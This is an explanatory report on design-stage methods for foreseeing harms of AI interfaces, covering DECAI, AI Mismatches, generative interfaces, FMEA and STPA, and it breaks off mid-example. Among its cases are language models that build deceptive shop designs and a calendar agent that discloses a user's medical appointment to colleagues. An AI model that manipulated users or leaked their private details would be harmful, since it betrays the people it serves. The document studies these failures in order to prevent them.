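# Methods for anticipating harms of AI-driven interfaces during design

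## What AI-driven interfaces are and why their harms are hard to foresee

An AI-driven interface is the part of a product through which people give input to an AI system and receive its output. The AI may also shape the interface itself. Examples include the scrolling screen of a video app and the box where people type questions for a chat assistant. Designers can try to work out whom such a product might hurt, and how, during the design stage, which runs from first concept to prototype. At that stage, no real user depends on the product yet and most of it is still easy to change. Designers' methods range from diagrams and workshops to simulated users. Three products illustrate the kinds of harm these methods need to anticipate.

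In a feed of short videos, a recommendation system picks each clip based on what the viewer has watched, liked or shared, and the next clip starts automatically. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) examine how such a feed could harm young viewers. They note that TikTok's "not interested" button is not beside the like button, so a viewer has to open the share menu or press and hold the screen to reach it. They suppose that most young users never find it. A teenager may then recognise a clip as harmful but have no easy way to signal this, while the system treats the viewing time as interest and serves more of the same. They offer this as a hypothesis for testing, but every step in it depends on the interface as well as the algorithm.

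A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. If someone asks about a medicine, the assistant replies in fluent prose, in what looks like a conversation. A user who knows little about either medicine or language models has few ways to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

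The third product edits a calendar. When a user types "find an hour with Maria this week", the software reads the calendar, moves a dentist's appointment, cancels a call and sends an invitation. If it picks the wrong Maria, the error affects more than the text on the screen. The user has lost the original appointment time, and someone who has never used the product is waiting for the cancelled call.

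### The basic terms

The calendar software is an agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a user's goal, such as sending messages, making purchases or editing files. Its autonomy is how much it does before involving the user again. An agent that rearranges a whole week before reporting back has far more autonomy than one that shows every change for approval. If Maria has an agent too, and the two agents negotiate a time, they form a multi-agent system, which consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another.

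A stakeholder is anyone a product affects. The person left waiting for the call is an indirect stakeholder, someone who is affected but does not use the product. Harm here means a loss to a person, group or institution, whether or not they use the product. Much research on interfaces uses a narrower sense. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that studies of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into actions they would not otherwise take, have mostly looked at direct effects on the individual user.

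*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "hazard", "harm" and "risk", which people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a harm under some conditions. For example, an agent might have permission to delete appointments but be unable to tell two patients named Maria apart. If it deletes the wrong Maria's appointment and she misses her treatment, the missed treatment is the harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a possible harm. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Designers therefore need some estimate of likelihood to rank risks, though they can remove a hazard without one.

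The last term, affordance, comes from design theory and refers to what a design feature invites, allows, discourages or prevents a user from doing. A button on a web page is a feature, the suggestion that one can click it is the affordance, and the submitted form is the outcome. Donald Norman brought the idea into design in 1988. In more recent work, which Ibrahim and colleagues adopt, affordances range in strength from demanding an action to refusing it, and they vary with the user and the circumstances. Hiding the "not interested" button discourages viewers from using it without preventing them, and probably discourages a hurried or inexperienced viewer more than a patient one.

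### Why the interface needs its own assessment

Much AI testing leaves out the interface. Ibrahim and colleagues give the examples of fairness audits that vary the inputs to a decision aid and observe its outputs, polarisation studies that run dummy accounts through a recommender, and safety benchmarks that check whether a language model produces undesirable text. These tests are useful, but almost everyone uses AI models through a product, and the same model can do harm in one product and none in another.

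The harms of AI-driven interfaces are hard to foresee partly because of how the product presents the output. In an experiment that Ibrahim's team reviewed, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told users that an AI system had good, evil or neutral motives. These statements changed how people understood and dealt with the system, although the underlying model stayed the same.

An interface can also cause harm through the input it collects. Zhang and colleagues studied privacy in ChatGPT and found that users who wanted to keep their conversations out of future training had to either give up their chat history or find an opt-out request in a page of frequently asked questions. At the time, these were the only two options, and none of the study's participants managed the second. Testing the language model would not have revealed this problem, because the model did not cause it.

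The user's ability to stop or undo what an AI does matters most when the AI can take actions. Two calendar agents built on the same model can make the same mistaken cancellation, but if one only drafts it and waits for a click, the user is just briefly irritated. If the other sends it at once, an undo function can restore the calendar entry, but not the time lost by someone who has already read the cancellation and gone home.

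For their review, Ibrahim's team searched the literature from 2000 to early 2024, found 295 records, kept 17 and added 10 from other sources. The review establishes that interfaces can cause harm that tests of the model miss. But because the search terms all named bad design in some form ("dark pattern", "manipulative interface" and the like), we can't use the review to estimate how often this happens.

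### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of identifying a technology's harms early predates AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, somebody must know that it has or will have them, and it must be possible to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology, but by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

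In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can see these effects, but changing the car now means changing many other things that have grown up around it. Collingridge called the early difficulty of predicting effects the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of changing the technology the control horn.

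He thought trying to improve prediction was hopeless and focused on making mistakes easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover an error quickly and easily and correct it with little effort. Keeping several technical options open also makes correction easier. Interface designers can readily apply this advice by building an undo function, having the system ask before it sends anything, and releasing to a few people first.

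If Collingridge was right about prediction, most methods for anticipating harms are a waste of effort. Croy objects that Collingridge's own remedy, corrigibility, requires some of the foresight he had ruled out. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer who has no idea what may go wrong cannot tell how much to spend on it, or where. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees. Although the electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, people could forecast its effects far better than those of the car of 1908, because they had lived with cars. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge himself as allowing something similar, since knowledge about a class of similar decisions may help people avoid big mistakes even when nobody yet has working knowledge of the technology in question.

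That view seems more reasonable, and design-stage methods have to rely on it. A new video feed resembles earlier feeds much more closely than an agent that spends money on a user's behalf does.

### What AI adds to the dilemma

Variable output makes harms harder to predict. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a session with a prototype shows only a sample of the product's behaviour. François and colleagues mention speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Researchers found invented material in the resulting patient records, including racial commentary and treatments that nobody had given. A tester who dictated twenty consultations might have found no errors.

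The product also adapts to its user. After a month, a viewer's behavior has partly shaped their feed, producing a version the designers never tested. Every like or long look changes what the feed shows next, which changes what the viewer does. Research on these loops is limited. Only about a quarter of the 27 articles in the review by Ibrahim and colleagues discussed long-term effects, mostly in brief remarks. The articles described the immediate effects of designs on people, but their accounts of later effects were speculative.

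Open-ended use also makes harms hard to foresee. An engineer looking for the hazards of an infusion pump can start from the pump's purpose, but people can type anything into a text box and use an AI assistant as a tutor, a lawyer, or a friend. Each use has its own harms and indirect stakeholders, and the designers may not have thought of it.

The control horn applies less to software than to cars, because a company can move a button overnight. But software still becomes harder to change as viewers form habits, businesses build routines around an assistant, and other programs come to rely on how an agent works. A later update also can't recall messages the agent has already sent.

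### The legal duty to foresee

European law will require this kind of foresight for some products. The AI Act's risk management rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9* as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse arising from human behaviour or interaction with other AI systems. The duty covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, and providers must test the system before it goes on the market. Article 9 does not prescribe a method for finding the risks. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation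 (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including certain biometric systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product rules in Annex I. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes systems never meant for this purpose if their "user-facing functionalities", design or capabilities make that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and they lack adequate safeguards.

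### Listing harms and foreseeing them

In *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile*, the science writer Ball calls technology companies and designers "notoriously poor" at anticipating the unintended consequences of their products. Testing this claim requires a standard for what counts as anticipating a consequence.

Foreseeing a harm means naming, before release, who will suffer it, how, and under what conditions, precisely enough that events could prove the prediction wrong and a designer would know what to change. For example, a team might predict that young viewers will not find the button for stopping unwanted clips, so the feed will keep serving them. The team could find out within a week whether this is true. A long list of general harms does not meet this standard. Any team can quickly list "addiction", "misinformation" and "loss of privacy", and one of the three will fit almost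 anything that later goes wrong with a feed.

When a team foresees a harm and changes the design to prevent it, the correct warning can later look like a false alarm because the harm never happened. Checking lists of predicted harms against later accidents will therefore fail to credit some of the best predictions. A fair test needs a comparison, for instance with a similar product whose makers left the hazard in, or between versions of a prototype with and without the hazard.

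The evidence on methods for anticipating harms is seldom straightforward, and it takes several forms. Models of the interface and hazard analyses yield hypotheses about what could go wrong. Interviews and workshops record which harms designers think of, and user studies of tools that suggest possible harms measure how many more they think of with help. Incident repositories are public collections of reported cases in which deployed AI systems caused harm or controversy. Simulations test a prototype with artificial users, and laboratory experiments examine how several agents interact. Readers have to ask whether each kind of evidence shows that people foresaw harms or only that they listed more of them.

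## Models that derive harms from interface features

Before they have a prototype, designers can reason from a product's features to the harms those features might cause. One method is Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI), which Ibrahim and colleagues built on their literature review. In another, AI Mismatches, designers first consider whether AI can do the planned job well enough. Both methods need little more than a description of the product.

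### Four kinds of harmful design

Twelve of the 27 articles in the review dealt with recommendation systems and seven with conversational systems. The rest covered voice assistants, decision aids, a home robot and a few other products. Ibrahim's team sorted the harmful designs they found into four categories.

The first kind of interface feature is the dark pattern, such as ChatGPT's obscure opt-out from training or phone notifications from social agents that nag people into conversation. The second is human-like cues, such as a cute robot body or a chatbot's talk of its feelings, which can lead people to trust a system and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. The third is misleading explanations. People tend to credit a system with more ability when it explains itself, whatever the explanation contains, and a display can highlight the harmless part of an explanation while hiding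 the rest.

The fourth category is lack of friction. Autoplay and endless scrolling make it easy for people to keep watching without deciding to, so their behaviour drifts from what they would choose on reflection. An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues suggests that this drift can spread to algorithms. People favoured their own group more when acting automatically than their stated preferences implied, and the algorithm learned from the automatic behaviour.

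The team counts a design as harmful if it harms users, whatever its designers intended, so the categories are useful for checking well-meant work. But the articles contained little about long-term effects, and DECAI is largely an attempt to fill that gap.

### The interface as part of a control loop

DECAI borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-adjusting systems. Safety engineers use the same theory in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, the room temperature is the process it regulates, the heater is the actuator that carries out the thermostat's commands, and a thermometer is the sensor that measures the temperature. In DECAI, the AI is the controller and the user is the process. The interface is both actuator and sensor because it presents the AI's output and records the user's response.

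| Symbol | Meaning | Example in a video feed |
|---|---|---|
| O(t) | the AI's output at time t | the next batch of clips |
| I(t) | the user's input at time t | likes, shares, watch time |
| C(user) | the user's condition | little technical skill |
| d | a design feature | a hidden "not interested" button |
| A(d, t) | what the feature affords at time t | discourages signalling disinterest |
| α | the weight of the input in the next output | how far one watched clip shifts the feed |

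An affordance in DECAI consists of a user action and a strength. The strengths run from "demand" through "encourage", "request", "allow" and "discourage" to "refuse". For example, a chat window with no way to edit sent messages "refuses" editing, and placing a button in a submenu "discourages" pressing it.

The loop starts with whatever the system has at time zero: interests the user has picked, data from third parties such as cookies, or a default setting. After that, each output depends on the previous one and on the user's input:

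O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t))

Here I(t) is the input the interface records, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, when a viewer keeps watching a clip out of shock, the AI may receive only the watch time.

Assessors cannot calculate anything from this rule as it stands because the function f is unspecified. Affordances are supposed to vary with the user, yet C(user) is not an input to any of DECAI's functions, so assessors have to account for it themselves. Ibrahim's team sets DECAI's control objective, the equivalent of a thermostat's target temperature, as the least possible harm to the user. That is the assessor's goal, but a commercial feed may well be optimized for something else, such as watch time. An assessor who forgets this will wrongly expect the loop to correct itself.

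### The hidden button, stage by stage

Assessors apply DECAI in five stages, and Ibrahim's team illustrates them with TikTok's "not interested" button.

The team begins by describing the user's condition in terms of five factors: cognitive ability, technical skill, knowledge of the subject, context of use and emotional state. For young viewers it picks two of these, assuming that most are more impressionable than adults and know less about the topics they watch, and so judge a clip by surface features such as the popularity of its source.

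In the second stage, the team lists features and their affordances. On the output side, autoplay and endless scrolling discourage deliberate viewing and encourage longer sessions, and missing "sponsored" labels discourage viewers from thinking about a creator's motives. On the input side, suggested search terms encourage viewers to go deeper into a topic they have just seen, while the button's position discourages them from saying they have had enough. The team selects the button for closer study.

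In stage three, the assessors work out the effect on the user, which gives the hypothesis described earlier, that young viewers miss the button and the feed misreads their viewing. Stage four concerns change over time. Under DECAI, assessors generally assume that repeated use strengthens an affordance in its original direction unless something intervenes, so endless scrolling might at first encourage more viewing and later demand it. The opposite could also happen if a viewer who has watched many distressing clips in a row starts looking for the button, and the assessors ask when and under what conditions this occurs.

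Stage five covers timing: how often the interface records input, how often the AI processes it and how often the feed changes. Outsiders rarely have this information, and the team leaves the stage out of its case studies. The developers have it during design, which gives them an advantage over later auditors.

### How a small difference grows

An example with invented numbers shows why the loop matters. Suppose harmful clips make up 2% of a teenager's feed, and each round of watching and updating increases that share by a tenth. After 10 rounds the share is 5.2%, and after 30 rounds it is 2% × 1.1³⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose the designers add an easily reached "not interested" button, which changes the recommendation algorithm's input but not the algorithm itself, and this cuts the growth to 2% a round. After 30 rounds the share is 2% × 1.02³⁰, or about 3.6%.

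After three rounds the shares in the two feeds are 2.7% and 2.1%, and a tester who spent an afternoon with each prototype would probably not notice the difference. Steady growth also cannot last, since at 10% a round the share would pass 100% in round 42. DECAI gives no way to work out where a real feed would level off, or whether its growth rate is 10%, 2% or zero, so those numbers have to come from experiments.

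### Testing the hypotheses

Some of the evidence is older than DECAI. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 automated accounts, a simple kind of simulated user. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then tried 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations. Watching raised the share of far-right videos on the homepage from 2% to 20%, and that of videos attacking religion from 11% to 37%, but no topic filled more than half of the recommendations. The "not interested" button then removed an average of 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations, while clicking "dislike" on recommended videos removed only 30%. No method made a significant difference to the recommendations beside a video.

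The same researchers surveyed American adults and estimated that 94% knew of the dislike button, while 44% did not know that "not interested" existed. The dislike button was the best-known control but among the weakest. This supports the general idea behind DECAI's hypothesis, but not the claim that most users miss the button. The survey also included no teenagers.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's phone app. They trained an account to like a topic and copied its viewing history to new accounts, so any later difference had to come from what each account did next or from chance. In a first test with cooking videos, the feed was 30.5% cooking for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested", which was close to an untrained feed. These last accounts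 pressed the button after watching the clip, so the explicit signal evidently outweighed the watch time.

This makes the button's position matter more, because a control that works is hard to reach. But the experiment also found that quickly swiping past a clip sends a signal, which DECAI's hypothesis overlooks. In 5 of 15 further runs, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, skipping worked about as well as the button. When accounts began watching the topic again, it came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button.

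Kaplan and colleagues caution that real people are less persistent than the accounts in their study, which reacted to every clip the software recognised as on-topic. Neither study tested whether teenagers find the button, or compared a feed that hides it with one that displays it. That comparison would test the hypothesis directly, and a company could run it on a prototype.

Some evidence also supports DECAI's assumption that watch time is a poor guide to what people want. In data from a short-video service, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found videos with long watch times that viewers had flagged as unwanted.

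DECAI's second case study has less empirical support. Its hypothesis is that when people ask a chatbot for medical advice, human-like cues lead them to trust wrong answers and disclose too much. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, emojis, a varying response speed and a warm manner, and the least human-like was plain and factual. People found the first version more human-like and wrote more to it, but in a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave both versions practically the same amount.

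Some countries differed from the average. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when it had the human-like appearance and style without the extra warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country, these results are only suggestive, but they point to a gap in DECAI, whose five user conditions do not include culture. The medical hypothesis remains open, because the participants chatted for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food, and a frightened patient may behave differently.

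DECAI has so far identified features that do affect people, but it has been less reliable at predicting how, and it cannot estimate the size of an effect. It also models only one user and one AI system, so it omits indirect stakeholders such as the person waiting for a cancelled call. Ibrahim's team leaves agents to later work, but suggests that seamless interfaces may be especially damaging with agents because friction gives people a chance to interrupt.

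### Comparing what a concept needs with what AI can do

DECAI assumes that the AI's task is sensible. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) argues that some concepts are unworkable before anyone writes code, because they need better performance than a team can realistically achieve. Performance here means how well the system meets a human need, which may differ from its score on a technical test. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, where the recipient can guess a garbled word, but not for a court transcript.

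The team worked from 774 cases. Of these, 261 were cases in which AI had caused harm, drawn from two incident repositories and the research literature. Another 449 were industry case studies, and 64 were widely used applications such as Siri. The researchers left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they were studying harm from systems used as intended. Five of them labelled the causes of failure in each case and met weekly for a year to group the labels, with comments from outside academics, data scientists and designers.

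The result is a set of seven grids, or matrices, each with three rows and three columns. A team places its concept in a cell, and the colour of the cell indicates the risk. Three of the matrices are central:

- **Required performance** sets the performance the team expects against the minimum that would make the product useful and safe.
- **Disparate performance** sets the expected gap between groups of people against the importance of avoiding such a gap.
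- **Cost of errors** sets expected performance against the severity of the consequences when the system is wrong.

The other four help a team fill in these three by covering the quality of the data, important factors missing from it, users' tolerance for errors, and how hard errors are to detect and repair. For example, a lawyer who drafts a motion with ChatGPT has to check every citation in case it is invented, which can use up the time the tool saved.

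The main worked example compares two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child maltreatment, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the likelihood that the child will enter foster care within two years. Hotline workers use the score to help decide whether to investigate, and a score above a certain threshold leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. The other system, Hello Baby, makes a similar prediction for newborns, but the county uses it to offer families voluntary support.

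Both systems rely on public records that are patchy, often out of date and affected by the biases of earlier welfare workers. At the end of 2014, a change in state law required more people to report suspected abuse, which made the records even less consistent. These flaws are tolerable in Hello Baby because a wrongly flagged family can decline the help it is offered, and a missed family can still use services open to everyone. An error by the screening tool can help to separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance, which is unlikely given its data. Low-income and minority families are over-represented in the records and are affected by more of the errors.

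The predictions are similar, and the difference in risk comes mostly from how people use them. Similarly, moderate accuracy is enough for a calendar agent that only drafts cancellations, but not for one that sends them unchecked. Changing the interface can therefore move a concept into a safer cell even if the model doesn't improve.

The Allegheny case is weak evidence that the matrices can predict harm. The screening tool had already attracted heavy criticism, and the county had turned to Hello Baby after the tool's problems became known. The researchers also drew on the tool when they developed the matrices, so the matrices would naturally fit it. Saxena and colleagues describe their case studies as a preliminary assessment. In a proper test, teams would use the matrices to rate concepts they had not yet developed, and researchers would record the ratings and check years later which products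 did harm.

Another difficulty is that the matrices depend on designers' ratings of what AI can do, which Saxena's team notes designers tend to overestimate. These ratings also go out of date quickly. In another of the team's cases, a bot at the website Gizmodo wrote error-filled articles, and the team judged that language models could not sort out the different orders of the Star Wars films. Such a judgement needs checking again with each new generation of models. A general chat assistant also has no single level of required performance, since people use it both to brainstorm party themes and to ask about drug doses.

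### Interfaces that do not exist until someone uses them

Both methods assume that a team can describe its product in advance, which is no longer true when a model builds the interface on the spot. *Generative UI* (2026) presents a system that takes about a minute to turn a prompt into a custom page, which might include maps, a simulation or a game. Human raters overwhelmingly preferred these pages to the formatted text that chat assistants usually produce, so companies have good reason to offer such pages.

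*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator as a probability distribution over interfaces, so designers can inspect only a sample, and users will receive interfaces outside it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 500 lacks a working cancel button. A designer who inspects 100 random pages has an 82% chance of seeing no faulty page. If the product serves a million pages a day, about 2,000 of them will have the fault.

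Generated interfaces also complicate DECAI's second stage. Designers previously chose the feature d, and assessors could list it. In a generated interface, d is part of the AI's output, and two users who make the same request may get different controls.

Early studies show some of the ways generated interfaces fail. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), four models built interfaces for 300 tasks. Of the failures, 52.0% involved unsuccessful interaction with the interface and 44.5% involved wrong values in the resulting action. One page had a cabin-class field that the user could not change, and it submitted the wrong class even though the user's goal was fully specified. Omissions can be harder to spot. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) reports that a system for making shopping pages more accessible once dropped the link to an extended warranty. A shopper who had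 never seen the original page would not know the link was missing.

Models also reproduce dark patterns. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as carts and membership forms, and had interaction designers check each one. The designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them, such as a cart with no way to remove an item. A third of the prompts told the models to maximise sales and similar business measures. These prompts raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points over neutral ones, which still produced deceptive designs about half the time. Telling the models to follow principles of usable design lowered the rate by only 5.8 points. In a second study, a prompt built around human values lowered the rate most. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A developer could also review these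 components before publishing them, whereas a page generated for a single user may have no reviewer.

The proposed remedies mostly have designers set rules for screens instead of designing each screen. Ryskeldiev suggests that designers write "generation policies" that specify what every page must keep (such as a price), what the model may rearrange, which changes need the user's consent, and what happens when generation fails. Lee and colleagues built a tool that learns from a designer's corrections to sample screens and uses them to steer later output. Twelve practitioners preferred the results to those of a strong alternative, but they judged whether the screens matched the intended design, which does not rule out screens that mislead people.

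Tests of generated interfaces are also at an early stage. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) checks whether an interface still works after a user requests several rounds of changes. It does not test accessibility, although *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) warned that generated interfaces may create barriers for people who rely on assistive technology. *EvoGenUI-Bench* states that the benchmark alone does not establish that such interfaces are safe in use.

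A team could still apply DECAI here by analysing the rules instead of a particular screen. If a policy requires a visible way to reject content, software can check each page for one before the user sees the page. Harms that come from a combination of features are harder to write rules for. A friendly tone and a box that asks about symptoms may each be harmless, but together they might lead a user to share more than they meant to. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) proposes automatic risk signals that send doubtful pages to a human reviewer. These signals have not yet been tested against human judgement.

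## Hazard analysis taken from safety engineering

Before a team writes rules for its screens, it has to know which dangers the rules should prevent. Safety engineers have methods for finding dangers before a product is in use, and researchers have begun to try two of them on AI products. Teams using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examine how each part of a product can fail. Teams using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examine how the parts, including the people, control one another, because a product can cause harm even when every part works.

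### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power stations. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it as a sequence of seven steps. Here they are for the calendar agent that confuses two people named Maria, with invented ratings:

1. List the functions. The agent has to find the person the user names.
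2. Name a failure mode, a way in which the function can go wrong. The agent picks the wrong Maria.
3. Describe the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. The agent cancels a patient's appointment and she misses her treatment, which rates a 9.
4. Find the cause and rate how often it will occur. The agent takes the first match in the address book, but few users have two Marias, so occurrence is 3.
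5. List the controls that could reveal the failure and rate detectability, where 10 means impossible to detect. The team's test accounts contain no duplicate names, which makes it an 8.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number: 9 × 3 × 8 = 216.
7. Choose a remedy, starting with the highest numbers. If the agent shows both Marias and asks which one the user means, occurrence might fall to 1 and the score to 72.

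The detectability scale is easy to read backwards. Rismani and colleagues describe it as running from least to most likely to be detected, but a team that followed this literally would give top priority to the failures its tests catch most easily.

The priority number can be the same for a serious harm and a minor one. Suppose the same agent cuts off long event titles on small phones. The severity is 3, the occurrence is 9, and the detectability is 8 because the team tests on large screens. Multiplying these gives 216, the same as for the missed treatment.

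*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, by the statistician Wheeler (2011), explains why such ties happen. The ratings only rank failures. A 9 is not three times as bad as a 3, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores. Under the car industry's criteria, a score of 360 could belong to a dangerous fault that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, or to a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but harder to detect. Wheeler would instead write the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first. The car industry's newer handbook has also replaced the priority number with classes that give severity the most weight.

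Changing the arithmetic doesn't make the ratings themselves more reliable. Before release, nobody knows how many users have two Marias. If occurrence could be anywhere from 1 to 9, this failure's score could range from 72 to 648, so the ranking depends heavily on the rating the team knows least about. A single score also hides disagreement. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists rated each failure independently. The team then discussed the differences until it agreed, but kept no formal record of them. It selected failures scoring 100 or more for further work, partly to keep their number manageable.

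Lists of failure modes can be long, and their length depends on who makes them. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports between 86 and 409 failure modes in published analyses of radiosurgery. Time is also a problem. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants had no time.

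### System-theoretic process analysis

A more basic limit of FMEA is that it starts from failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off. The device and the ferry had both worked as intended, so an engineer listing the ways each could fail would not have found the problem.

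STPA has four steps. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, another of the handbook's examples, shows how they fit together.

The analysts ask who has a stake in the system and what they value, then turn each value into a loss, such as the loss of the mission. Next they look for hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst-case environment. For the lander, one hazard is reaching the ground too fast. Designers must be able to influence a hazard, and its description must not name a cause such as "sensor failure", since this would narrow the search too early. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Reversing a hazard gives a first safety constraint. In this example, the lander must not reach the ground above a certain speed.

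Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. Each controller issues commands, called control actions. It also has a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls, which it updates from feedback. On the lander, software controlled the descent engines, and sensors in the legs provided feedback on touchdown. A human controller's process model is usually called a mental model. In DECAI, the AI was the controller and the user was the controlled process, but with an agent, the user also gives commands to the AI, which in turn controls a calendar or a mailbox.

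**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the command to fire the engines, they are:

- The controller does not give the command when safety requires it, so the lander falls unchecked.
- It gives the command when this is dangerous, for instance after touchdown.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

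**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why a controller might do any of these things. When the lander's legs unfolded, the sensors produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but they were not covered in the software requirements. The software's process model therefore wrongly showed the craft as landed, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres up. This scenario leads to a more specific constraint that the software must not treat a leg signal as a landing while the craft is still high above the surface.

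The last step of STPA, building scenarios, is the hardest to do systematically. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios to keep new practitioners from getting stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons.

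### What machine-learning practitioners thought of the methods

Rismani's team interviewed 30 people from six companies between June and August 2022 to find out whether either method would suit AI products. They all assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. After asking about their current practice, the interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then had ten minutes per method to imagine applying it to a system they had assessed before. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

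Their existing practice was loose and had no shared definition of risk. They searched the literature, brainstormed best and worst cases, tested the model and questioned product teams. Both methods appealed to them because each set out steps to follow in order. FMEA resembled exercises that some of them already did, and added explicit steps for identifying causes and ways to detect a failure. But it gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with the system, and it had no step for identifying whom a failure affects.

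STPA starts with that question. Participants also liked that it placed the model among other systems and people, which suggested more places to intervene. One researcher thought the unsafe control actions could correspond to design choices, which would make them most useful early in development. Others doubted that control loops could represent social life without distorting it, or wondered where to draw the boundary for something like ecological harm.

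Many of the obstacles were organizational. Product teams get credit for launching products, and some ethics reviews were optional. One product manager said of the two methods that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person". A researcher had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which the second step of STPA requires. Participants also asked how either method could work for a language model or image generator with no single purpose.

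The practitioners interviewed found the methods plausible, but nobody carried out a full analysis, so the interviews cannot show whether the methods reveal harms. The participants had no training in safety engineering and too little time to discuss causal scenarios properly. Martelaro and colleagues were less optimistic in an earlier interview study with eight participants, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Rismani's team adds that neither method can settle whether a product should exist. For example, applying them to software that classifies people by gender might make it slightly safer without addressing the objection to automating such judgements at all.

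### A calendar agent that reveals too much

Unlike a general-purpose model, an agent with one narrow job has a defined purpose. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent's language model can call three functions, or tools: `list_events` reads every event and its details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message.

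In one example, a user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" for noon tomorrow, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the medical appointment. This disclosure happens even though all three tools work and there is no attacker.

To anticipate this, the team begins with stakeholders. The user is a direct stakeholder and the other attendees are indirect ones. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about a change. The analysts then ask what behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements:

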